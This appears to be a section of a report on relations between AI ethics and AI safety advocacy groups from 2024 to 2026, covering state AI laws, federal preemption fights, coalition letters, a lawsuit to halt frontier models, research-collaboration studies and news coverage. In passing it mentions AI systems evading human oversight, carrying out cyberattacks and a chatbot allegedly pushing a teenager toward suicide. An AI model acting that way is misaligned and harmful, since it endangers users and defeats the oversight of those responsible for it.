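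MLex's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs legislation amending state's AI law* (2026) quoted Polis's office as saying, when he signed the replacement law, that it would keep Colorado "a top state for innovation and entrepreneurship". CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) gave more space to discrimination. It reported that James Coleman, the state Senate president, said he had applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing, then applied again two weeks later as James and got it. The article also quoted Polis's delight at lowering "the cost of doing business", but a hurried reader could easily miss that he was talking about a different law he had signed the same day.

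National coverage more often presented the dispute over Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as ideological. David Sacks used both the innovation and ideology frames in an April article in The Next Web (2026), complaining that a patchwork of state laws was difficult for "our innovators" and that Democratic states were trying to insert "their woke ideology" into AI models. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy against companies that distort their models for ideological reasons, and cited the Colorado ban. Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) pointed out that Colorado had already repealed it. A lawyer quoted in the article expected states to turn to subjects the parties agree on, such as deepfakes, children's safety and data centres.

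These articles are too few to measure the coverage as a whole, but they show that a law against discrimination could reach the public as a story about lost business or left-wing bias, with the people it was meant to protect mentioned near the end. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) instead reported that Trump wanted to stop states from enforcing "safety and discrimination restrictions", and discussed Colorado's law together with the safety laws of California and New York. In 2023 reporters had often presented these two kinds of regulation as rivals, but now the Trump administration was trying to block both.

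## Did ethics and safety groups act as allies?

Between 2024 and 2026, groups from the ethics and safety camps repeatedly took the same side on legislation, which they could do without any contact. Joint campaigns, which require closer cooperation, were less common and usually included consumer, labour or children's organisations. Sharing research and long-term aims would have gone further, but their research stayed mostly separate.

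### The supporters of SB 1047

Of SB 1047's three sponsors, only the Center for AI Safety was known mainly for warning about human extinction from AI. Encode Justice, another sponsor, began in 2020 as a student campaign against algorithms that would have scored defendants' risk before trial.

By the time of Newsom's veto, the bill's supporters included the service workers' union SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and more than 180 artists, most of them from Hollywood. More than 7,000 people signed a petition from Accountable Tech, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Few of these supporters had taken part in the 2023 dispute, and a group such as SAG-AFTRA could want AI companies to be accountable to the state without having a view on rogue superintelligence.

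The safety camp gained many new allies in California, but few of them were ethics researchers. The best-known ethics institutes mostly stayed out of the fight over the California bill. AI Now, Data & Society, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and the Algorithmic Justice League do not appear in the summary of supporters that the bill's sponsors circulated after the veto. The summary listed only some supporters, so their absence is weak evidence, but none of the four seems to have campaigned for or against the bill. Alex Hanna of DAIR complained about the attention the bill got, and AI Now wrote about it sympathetically only after the veto.

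### The ten-year moratorium

On 14 May 2025 the Republican-led House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a budget text that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which both ethics and safety groups had reason to oppose. According to MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*, it would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with a handful of exemptions. The moratorium would have endangered Colorado's discrimination law and any successor to SB 1047. Ethics groups could regard SB 1047 as the safety groups' bill, but the moratorium also threatened laws they themselves supported.

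Five days later 141 organisations sent Congress a letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The first signatory was Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group. The signatories mostly discussed present harms: chatbots that had sexual conversations with children, biased decisions in health care, and deepfake pornography of women and girls. Near the end, in almost their only mention of the safety camp's main concerns, they warned that unregulated AI might help someone attack critical infrastructure or make biological weapons.

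On 21 May Common Sense Media (2025), which advises families about media and technology, announced a separate letter from 77 groups, organised with Encode (formerly Encode Justice), the children's group Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. Encode was now helping to lead a coalition, though its partners were groups concerned about children rather than researchers who study algorithmic discrimination.

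The closest cooperation of 2025 between a safety group and critics of corporate power was probably a petition planned by Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), with Accountable Tech and the consumer organisation Public Citizen. They collected more than 25,000 signatures in two weeks. Carson defended rules for young people online and protections for artists. Alison Rice of Accountable Tech complained of a "race to the bottom" that ignored AI's "human and ethical impact". Accountable Tech had already campaigned for SB 1047.

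Senators revised the moratorium so that states that regulated AI might lose federal broadband money. Opposition to this version was very mixed and evidently didn't depend on agreement about AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* lists Data & Society, Public Citizen, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Data & Society wanted states to be able to stop landlords from setting rents by algorithm. Amodei thought ten years was far too long because AI might fundamentally change the world within two.

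Encode's contribution to the list was about deepfake pornography and scams against the elderly, which an ethics group might equally have chosen. Public statements can't establish whether its staff cared about those harms as much as about catastrophe or picked the examples most likely to persuade a senator. But the statements do show that by mid-2025 the two camps' arguments to Congress were hard to tell apart.

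On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates what the campaigners achieved, because most of the moratorium's former supporters also voted to remove it, and politicians rarely vote against their own proposal until it has already failed. States had also complained, and the National Conference of State Legislatures was one of the critics on the committee's list.

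### Who signed the letters

Trump's officials kept looking for another way to block state laws. On 23 July, the day Trump launched his action plan, many of the same organisations wrote to him that there was "no acceptable version of an AI moratorium" (Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025)). In November some members of Congress tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress always passes it. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025) has 255 signatories. Congress passed the defence bill without preemption.

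The letters of May and November show how much each camp contributed. Here, an organisation counts as part of the ethics camp only if it works mainly on the present harms of AI and other digital technology, such as surveillance or discrimination, and as part of the safety camp if it is best known for work on severe risks from advanced AI. Unions, general civil-rights groups and consumer organisations belong to neither, even if they employ AI specialists.

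On this strict count, eight of the May signatories belong to the ethics camp: Access Now, the Center for Democracy & Technology, Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology, Data & Society, DAIR, EPIC, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project and TechEquity. All eight signed again in November, when AI Now and TechTonic Justice joined them.

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | 141 | 255 |
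| Ethics camp | 8 | 10 |
| Safety camp | 2 (ARI, Encode) | 2 (Encode, Alliance for Secure AI) |
| Neither | 131 | 243 |

The two camps together made up about 7 per cent of the signatories in May and 5 per cent in November. Fight for the Future and the Tech Justice Law Project could reasonably be counted as ethics groups, and Encode's history could justify counting it in either camp. But even if the ethics figures were three times as high, more than four-fifths of the signatories would still belong to neither camp. Many of the groups that joined in November were parents' organisations, and a few were local opponents of data centres. This was more a large coalition that included a few ethics and safety groups than an alliance between the two camps.

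Some well-known groups signed neither letter, including the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the Algorithmic Justice League. ARI signed in May but not in November. Not signing doesn't mean that an organisation supported preemption. ARI continued to oppose it in 2026, and AI Now, which did not sign in May, has attacked it too. Groups stay off joint letters for many ordinary reasons, such as hearing about them late or preferring to write their own.

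### The executive order and the Great American AI Act

Trump then acted without Congress. Because a president cannot repeal state laws, he used an executive order in December 2025 to direct the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override them.

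On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a different proposal, a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but only for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI.

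The difference between regulating development and regulating use can be unclear. A state that makes landlords check their tenant-screening software for racial bias is regulating use, and its law should survive. But requiring the developer to test the underlying model for the same bias before selling it probably counts as regulating development. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states warned Congress that the technology industry would exploit such uncertainty in court (MacKenzie, in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*).

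The draft also included much that the safety camp wanted. AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The plans would also have to cover the risk of a model evading human oversight inside the company. The penalty for breaking the safety rules could reach $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the national standards.

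Obernolte and Trahan's draft tested the alliance harder than the moratorium had, because it offered safety groups national rules on catastrophic risk but would override state laws that mattered to other groups. The safety groups quoted by Roll Call rejected the offer. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft for addressing catastrophic risk and loss of control, but pointed out that states had done far more for children and consumers. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake".

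That could be solidarity or self-interest. Carson complained that the draft turned a floor for state laws into a ceiling, and the ceiling would also apply to frontier safety laws. A state that wanted stricter testing than the federal act required might have to wait three years. A bill that overrode discrimination laws but not safety laws would be a better test of the groups' loyalty to each other.

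Ethics and safety groups at least campaigned together. ARI gathered thousands of petitions from Trahan's home state with Public Citizen, Demand Progress, Encode and the youth group Design It For Us. It also held a press conference with union leaders and civil-rights and child-safety advocates. On 18 June Demand Progress published another letter, in which more than 130 groups argued that the feared patchwork of conflicting state laws "has not materialized", as Radio Free's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* reported.

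Congress had not passed the act by early December 2026. In July, members of the House introduced a separate bill based on the act's requirements for audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The Democrats' victory in the November midterms made stricter regulation more likely but did not remove the threat of preemption, since Trahan is a Democrat and the bill that AI Now attacked a week after the election also had support from both parties. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to remain a patchwork for now, though a federal standard could follow.

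### A lawsuit to stop new models

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits went much further than any of these letters by asking a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative (which campaigns for children's safety online) and the Irreplaceable Education Fund.

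The advocacy groups suing OpenAI, Google and Anthropic base their case on California's laws against unfair business practices (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). They cite cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems, and company leaders' own warnings that the technology could someday destroy humanity. They argue that no other industry may treat unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all" (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

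Public Citizen, a consumer organisation founded in the 1970s, has adopted the safety camp's most serious fear and its most drastic remedy. Its *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) puts bioweapons and cyberattacks in the headline, and the organisation wants a judge to impose a halt, which the 2023 pause letter only requested. Warnings of the kind that some critics had dismissed as advertising are now evidence against the companies.

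The lawsuit is good evidence that at least one safety group can plan an ambitious campaign with people outside its own camp. But none of the plaintiffs is an ethics research institute, so it does little to show an alliance with ethics researchers. That same month, Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now still distinguished real safety concerns from claims about extinction that she considers unsubstantiated. The lawsuit also shows that alliances can be temporary, since Amodei and Public Citizen had both opposed the moratorium in 2025 and Public Citizen was now suing his company.

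### Do the researchers work together?

The evidence about research suggests less cooperation. Roytburg and Miller found that researchers mostly write with people in their own camp. They also looked for the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers, where each person in a chain has written with the next. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors appeared in 58 per cent of these chains, so they concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few people and would be easy to lose.

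Their own control test weakens that conclusion. When they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the same authors, the best-connected 1 per cent still lay on about 53 per cent of the chains. Most of the concentration seems to arise because academic networks typically include a few people who write with many others.

Another of their measurements is better evidence of a divide, though the gap it shows is fairly modest. They found that 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were assigned at random.

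In a 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score 3,555 AI ethics and safety papers on how seriously they engaged with the other field's positions and how far they combined the two fields' ideas, each on a scale from 1 to 4. They classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as "disengaged", meaning that the papers scored below 3 on both scales. Only 59 papers did what they call critical bridging, in which researchers take the disagreements seriously and also look for shared problems. Another 72 put the two sets of concerns side by side without much argument, and 32 attacked the other field.

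These small numbers are approximate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, and at first their scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and sometimes changed their minds.

The word "disengaged" is slightly misleading. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their method can't distinguish researchers who refuse from those whose work doesn't bear on the tensions. Someone measuring the errors of a facial recognition system has no reason to discuss runaway AI. I read the 95.4 per cent figure as evidence that the fields mostly ignore each other.

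Less than 1 per cent of papers were openly hostile. The share was about four times as high among ethics papers as among safety papers, but still only 1.5 per cent. The conflict that many reporters described in 2023 took place mainly in open letters, interviews and social media posts.

The two fields overlap most often on how to align AI systems with human values. Some ethics researchers use safety methods to ask whose values a system should follow. Others doubt that anyone can combine many people's conflicting values into a single target for a machine. About a third of the bridging papers and a similar share of the confrontational ones discuss training a system to follow people's preferences or moral judgments, so the fields cooperate in some papers on this topic and clash in others.

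*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 experts and interviewed 17, mainly about why so few studies of AI's risks involve human participants. Of the 93 surveyed, 77 identified with more than one area of research. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines the least.

Respondents from the technical, social and governance fields largely agreed on how serious each of the survey's four hypothetical risks was, and they rated both biased decisions and human extinction as high risks. This agreement may not extend to the two camps as a whole, because Bo and colleagues recruited most of their participants through the conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, which exists to bring the fields together. People who regard extinction as a marketing slogan would be less likely to attend.

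### Money, companies and priorities

Several of these unusually cooperative researchers valued the conference but felt that it still reflected AI safety more than AI ethics. One governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that "the safety groups have money and presence". Another participant said that attempts to bring the fields together there "didn't quite work this year". An ethics researcher may reasonably hesitate to join a shared project if the other side pays for it and chooses the questions.

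A related problem is that much of the safety camp's technical work happens inside the AI companies that Public Citizen is suing. A policy manager at a non-profit told Bo and colleagues that companies have "business incentives" to make their models look robust, and thought it very problematic that people trust the companies' scientists so readily. Safety researchers can correctly answer that they need access to the newest models, which only the companies have, but this doesn't make the evidence any more independent.

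The deepest disagreement is about priorities. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), written with Serena Oduro of Data & Society, quotes Max Tegmark's remark that once people are extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". His reasoning is hard to fault if extinction is likely. But someone jailed because of a faulty face-recognition match cannot wait for the larger danger to pass, and may suspect that harms like hers will never be addressed.

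Silva examined the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Over those years safety research grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of all papers, and in 2025 it overtook ethics, with 1,282 papers against 1,213. Eleven per cent of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

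Part of this difference comes from Silva's definitions. Silva classified most work on social bias as ethics from the start, and did not count a warning about catastrophe as a mention of harm to people, so a paper about preventing a pandemic could fall among the 89 per cent. Silva acknowledges the first problem and also used measures that did not depend on the labels. For example, only three of the 254 papers about race described racial harm in the language of safety.

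One of Silva's examples is hard to dismiss as a matter of definition. Developers train filters to remove toxic language from a model's output, and several studies have found that these filters wrongly penalise speakers of African American English. The harm comes from a safety measure, but researchers publish the studies as ethics work. The two groups seem to have an obvious reason to cooperate here, since those who build the filters and those who find their faults both want them to work.

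Silva also criticises the safety movement's origins, drawing on an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that connects the movement's ideas about intelligence to eugenics. Someone who accepts that argument will object morally to working with the safety camp, and a joint letter about state laws won't change that. Safety researchers can reply that an idea's history doesn't settle whether it is true. An engineered pathogen would also kill the people Silva wants to protect, and might well kill the poorest first.

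Roytburg and Miller describe a more practical complaint in the other direction, from engineers who worry that ethics researchers ask for things like justice or inclusion without specifying what a developer should change in a model. Ethics researchers might answer that some problems come from how a landlord or police force uses the system, and that changing the model would not fix them.

Groups with such different priorities can easily work together against a moratorium that threatens all their laws. Working together is harder when legislators have limited time and must choose which bills to pass, as in California in 2024, when both houses passed the safety bill but the discrimination bill never reached the governor.

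## Did journalists notice the alliance?

A few journalists noticed that the ethics and safety camps shared an opponent. More noticed that an unusual mix of people opposed the ban on state AI laws, but they usually described this as agreement between left and right. Hardly anyone reported that groups from both sides of the 2023 quarrel were now signing the same letters. Those groups supplied fewer than a tenth of the signatures, so there may have been little alliance to report.

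### A common opponent

Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's 2024 article *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* that the quarrel was distracting both camps from companies that wanted no regulation at all. He counted thirty lobbyists working on AI for Meta and about ten for IBM. Members of the European Parliament held two-thirds of their 2023 meetings about AI with industry and trade associations.

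Hashim also suspected companies of encouraging the quarrel. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, had urged people to worry about "current problems" instead of "speculative future risks", much as the ethics camp did. Hashim doubted that Meta cared about present harms. He thought infighting among advocates was a good way to stop any regulation from passing.

Hashim told his readers that he belonged to the safety community. His appeal for unity required less of that community than of ethics researchers such as Deborah Raji, who would have had to set aside their complaints about the safety groups' growing influence in Washington. He answered those complaints by saying that safety groups spent far less than technology companies. That is true, but a group can spend far less than Meta and still have much more money than its critics in universities. Hashim did say that both camps had supported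 the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order, but he was mostly describing an alliance that he wanted and did not yet see.

By September 2024 reporters had a coalition to write about. In *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024), The Verge published letters supporting SB 1047 from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, a committee that helps elect progressive women. The article described "odd political coalitions", with Elon Musk on the same side as unions and social justice groups, and Nancy Pelosi on the same side as Marc Andreessen.

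NOW's president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge that she was worried about how unregulated AI could affect women and saw the bill as part of a broader effort to hold big technology companies accountable. In her letter, she combined the two camps' arguments, writing that the dangers AI experts warned about "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women". The bill did little about the issues that organizations such as NOW and SAG-AFTRA normally work on, but they could support it alongside narrower bills. SAG-AFTRA, for example, had also endorsed a bill on digital replicas of performers.

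Later that month The Verge quoted the comedian Adam Conover, who dismissed much of the talk about a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing". Emily Bender might have said the same. But Conover wanted Newsom to sign the bill, because "the billionaires who run this industry really are causing real risks". He is one of the clearest examples in the coverage of someone who shared the ethics camp's opinion of doomsday talk and still supported the safety camp's bill.

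But Conover is not an ethics researcher, and the article about the three letters focused mainly on political parties. It called AI a rare issue that "hasn't yet sorted into clear partisan camps". Its reporter quoted Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, but nobody from an ethics institute.

Sharon Goldman of Fortune did write about both camps. In *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* (2025), written the day after Trump launched his action plan, she called the launch a victory lap for the accelerationists. She thought their outlook had "almost entirely displaced" the people who worked on AI ethics and safety under Biden, from experts on fairness to researchers who warned of existential risk. Goldman wrote that the two camps had often disagreed about priorities and tone, but both believed that AI needed thoughtful guardrails.

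This is probably the most direct statement by a mainstream reporter that the old opponents now had something in common. But a shared belief and a shared defeat do not make an alliance, and Goldman mentioned no joint letter, campaign or meeting. She also left out the Senate's vote against the moratorium three weeks earlier, when groups from both camps had been on the winning side. She expected that if the camps regained influence, it would be because something went wrong and the public pushed back.

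### Reports of the Senate vote

Ethics and safety groups had both campaigned for the result of the Senate's 99–1 vote on 1 July 2025, but many reporters covered it as a story about senators. Reuters's *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (Morgan and Shepardson, 2025) quoted only politicians and explained how the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn had agreed to a five-year version of the moratorium with Ted Cruz and then abandoned it.

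The AP's report, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025), gave most of the credit to governors and state officials. It mentioned "AI safety advocates" without naming any, and quoted both the head of Common Sense Media and Megan Garcia, who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

CNN (2025) wrote that the moratorium had alarmed technology workers, academics, advocacy groups and state regulators, and quoted Public Citizen. The Markup (2025) described a broader group of opponents, including the Teamsters union, the civil-rights organisation NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. A lawyer at the Consumer Federation of America told The Markup that pressure from a wide range of groups had been decisive in defeating the moratorium. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI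 regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law* credited the defeat to labour groups, state officials and child privacy advocates.

Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025) focused on a split among Trump's advisers. Many wanted light regulation so that America would stay ahead of China, but others feared that the moratorium would stop states from protecting children on social media. It quoted Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), from the safety camp, alongside the Campaign Legal Center and Issue One, two groups that work mainly on elections and political money.

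TIME's reporters came closest to describing an alliance. Perrigo and Chow (2025), in *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*, wrote that "vocal coalitions in both parties" had attacked Blackburn's compromise. About 140 mostly left-leaning groups, including Encode and Common Sense Media, signed a letter warning that its vague standards would let companies challenge almost any state law in court. From the right, Steve Bannon said he had phoned Blackburn. But Perrigo and Chow described two separate campaigns against the compromise, and did not distinguish among the 140 groups.

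Longer articles that autumn paid more attention to this alliance between left and right. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, written for Transformer, Woolf described a "rare alliance" between left-wing Democrats such as Bernie Sanders, union leaders, very religious conservatives and populists such as Bannon. In November, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, by Semafor's politics reporter Weigel (2025), described voters and politicians of both parties who were angry with the AI industry. Weigel found Democrats winning local elections by campaigning against data-centre costs, and Trump's supporters worrying about jobs and chatbots.

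The table compares these two articles with six of the reports on the vote, all published between 1 and 3 July. The articles are a convenience sample from established outlets, and anyone can read them in full, but they can't show how common any kind of coverage was. The table uses the same strict categories applied to the coalition letters above, so Public Citizen, Common Sense Media and the Consumer Federation of America belong to neither camp.

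| Report | Sides named | Ethics groups quoted | Safety groups quoted | Alliance mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan and Shepardson, Reuters | Senators and Republican governors; Google and OpenAI | None | None | No |
| Brown and O'Brien, AP | Governors, state officials, parents; Cruz and the AI industry | None | None | Only between two senators |
| CNN | Academics, tech workers, advocacy groups, state officials; some tech leaders | None | None | No |
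| The Markup | Unions, civil-rights groups, evangelicals, politicians; the tech lobby | None | None | A wide range of groups |
| Axios | Two groups of Trump advisers; states and Cruz | None | ARI | No |
| Perrigo and Chow, TIME | Left-leaning groups and Trump supporters; the tech industry | None | Future of Life Institute | Left and right, acting separately |
| Woolf, Transformer | The left, unions, religious and populist right; the tech industry | None | ARI, Alliance for Secure AI, AI Policy Network | Yes, of left and right |
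| Weigel, Semafor | Populists in both parties; the AI industry and Trump | None | None | Shared anger, no joint campaign |

None of the eight reports mentions ethics and safety groups working together. The column for ethics groups is empty partly because the definition is strict. Counting consumer organisations would add two, in the reports by CNN and The Markup. But none of the eight mentions that Data & Society or the Center for Democracy & Technology had opposed the moratorium.

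MIT Technology Review did interview someone from an ethics institute, Amba Kak, a co-director of the AI Now Institute. She said that a "much broader and more diverse coalition" now supported AI regulation, and that anxiety about AI was creating "solidarities that maybe didn't exist before". In the remarks her institute reposted, she was referring to people of all classes, not safety researchers. She also saw how such a coalition might fail: "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want."

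### How much credit did safety groups deserve?

Hashim was unusual in asking which groups had changed the result. On the Monday before the vote, he had written that the safety movement kept losing every major policy fight, but it won one less than a day later. In Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, he admitted that he had embarrassed himself, then traced what had happened.

Blackburn had accepted Cruz's compromise because she believed it would exempt state laws on children's safety and on the use of performers' voices and likenesses. LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis on the Sunday night suggesting that the text might not exempt them. Other advocacy groups passed the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, while Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis were calling Blackburn's office. By Monday night she had changed sides. Hashim thought she might not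 have done so without Encode, ARI and LawAI.

But Hashim refused to call this a victory for AI safety. Many of the moratorium's opponents were worried about child safety and other near-term issues, and he thought "anti-tech groups" had won. He bet that the moratorium would have passed if it had blocked only laws like SB 1047. This can't be tested, but Blackburn's behaviour supports it, since she was ready to accept a five-year ban as long as her own causes were protected. Hashim's account also suggests why an alliance with safety groups was easy to miss. Their most useful contribution may have been legal analysis of child-safety law, which journalists might not have connected with concerns about superintelligence.

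### Why reporters saw left and right

Conflict between political parties is easy to report. Most readers can tell at once that it is strange for Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders to agree, but to find it strange that Encode and Data & Society agree, they would need to know what each organisation does and what people in their fields had said about each other two years earlier. A reporter writing on the morning of a 4 a.m. vote would need several paragraphs to explain this background, and would have to cut material about the senators who had just voted.

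Party politics also shaped coverage after the vote. When a second attempt at preemption failed in December, Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* again stressed the breadth of the political opposition. In January 2026 the conservative Daily Signal ran Mitchell's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (2026), which divided the right into accelerationist, populist, pro-family and national-security coalitions. One of Mitchell's interviewees said the last three had formed an alliance against the accelerationists. Another, the writer Joe Allen, thought Sanders might one day ally with Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida. None of these alliances is between the ethics and safety camps of 2023.

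Perhaps different reporters were also covering the dispute. Weigel covers politics and Mitchell covers the White House, so neither had much reason to remember an argument between academics and people who wrote open letters. This can explain only part of the pattern, because Matt O'Brien of the AP and Billy Perrigo of TIME cover technology, and their reports of the vote also left out the ethics camp.

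How the groups described themselves probably mattered more. Woolf describes ARI as a bipartisan organisation "pushing for AI safeguards", and its spokesman gives a law against non-consensual deepfakes as an example of a good law. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI told Woolf that critics of AI had "two big buckets" of concerns, immediate harms and existential threats. The two camps' concerns now belonged to one movement, although her examples of immediate harms were about children and chatbots, not discrimination.

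Max Tegmark's statement to TIME is another example. He said company leaders admit they cannot control their own systems, which is the Future of Life Institute's usual argument, but added that this threatens "families and jobs across America". A reporter who heard this from Tegmark, and something similar from a parents' group and a union, could easily conclude that they were all consumer advocates, which would be a reasonable description of what they said.

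Ethics groups also commented. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) appeared on the day of the vote and thanked four senators, two from each party, for making sure that "states can protect their citizens". Reporters could have quoted it in time for their deadlines, but it would have added little to Public Citizen's statement, which also praised states for protecting people. The closest the AP's report came to mentioning discrimination law was a remark by Cruz, who blamed his defeat on enemies including left-wing groups who wanted to "mandate woke AI".

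Leading the Future, another opponent of state regulation, blamed the other camp. It is a political fund, or *super PAC*, that technology investors set up to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly who had sponsored a law on frontier models. The fund's spokesman told Weigel that Bores was acting for the effective altruism movement. Cruz had seen woke activists behind the opposition, so he and the spokesman together identified both camps.

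Bores combined the two camps' concerns. He told Weigel that he would be an obstacle to the industry's control "over the American worker, over our kids, over the environment", though his law was about safety standards. The following June, when Bores lost his primary for a seat in Congress, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) called him a "pro-AI safety candidate" and Leading the Future a "pro-AI industry super PAC". Those labels are fairly accurate, but they leave out that Bores had campaigned on jobs and pollution.

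Leaving out the alliance between ethics and safety groups was partly a fair editorial judgment, since "unions, parents and governors" is a better short description of the coalition against preemption than "ethics and safety groups" would be. But the alliance was a smaller story that readers of the 2023 articles might have wanted. They had learned from those articles that the two camps were opponents, and few reporters later told them that the camps no longer opposed each other on legislation.

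### Who pays for AI journalism?

Some critics of the safety camp worried instead that its donors were paying for the coverage. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Justen's employer, trains journalists for three months and then places them in newsrooms for nine months. Its *Fellowship* page lists CBS News, TIME and MIT Technology Review among past hosts.

In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had quietly sent legal threats to non-profits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about the reporter, a Tarbell fellow. Tarbell's funders included the Future of Life Institute, which NBC's story mentioned, and NBC added a note disclosing the connection. OpenAI objected to the story's funding, not to its reporting, and declined to comment when Semafor asked about the complaint.

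Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said there was a strict firewall between its donors and its fellows' work. He called it "telling" that OpenAI was attacking the reporting without addressing its findings. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, told Tani that fellows answer to the newsroom's own editors, but would not speak on the record. An executive at another outlet that had worked with Tarbell said OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". Coefficient Giving, Tarbell's main funder, said it had no part in coverage decisions.

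*Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a critical Washington Examiner article from around the same time, also included Tarbell's defence. Crosson told the paper that Tarbell supports journalism "from a wide range of perspectives", and Tarbell says it does not choose fellows for their ideology.

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of grants related to AI safety, shows that Tarbell had received about $26 million by October 2026. Coefficient Giving had supplied 89 per cent, the Future of Life Institute $150,000, and Jaan Tallinn, the institute's co-founder, another $2.1 million. OpenAI had complained about one of the smaller donors, but it was right that people worried about catastrophic AI provide most of the money. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, the outlet that wrote most about the safety groups' part in defeating the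 moratorium.

Techdirt's review of 2024 had made a much bigger accusation, that a movement backed by effective altruists "took over" media coverage of AI in 2023. Its evidence includes large grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to two YouTube channels that make educational videos. This evidence shows that donors paid for a lot of communication about existential risk, but not that they changed what newspapers printed. ChatGPT would surely have drawn reporters to the subject without them.

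Tani thought Tarbell's fellows had produced real scoops, including stories critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. But he advised editors to think twice about journalists paid by an organisation with a point of view when trust in the media is very low. Semafor itself had taken a Tarbell fellow, but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

A donor can influence coverage by deciding which subjects get more reporters. In October 2026 the Tarbell Center promised newsrooms at least $10 million in grants by the end of 2027. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) was the first report of the plan. The priorities listed in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) include frontier companies, lobbying, AI policy, China and jobs, but not discrimination or surveillance. Newsrooms keep control of what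 they write, but an editor who wants a reporter on OpenAI's lobbyists has a better chance of a grant than one who wants a reporter on tenant screening. The reporter covering lobbyists will write more stories about safety advocates and industry.

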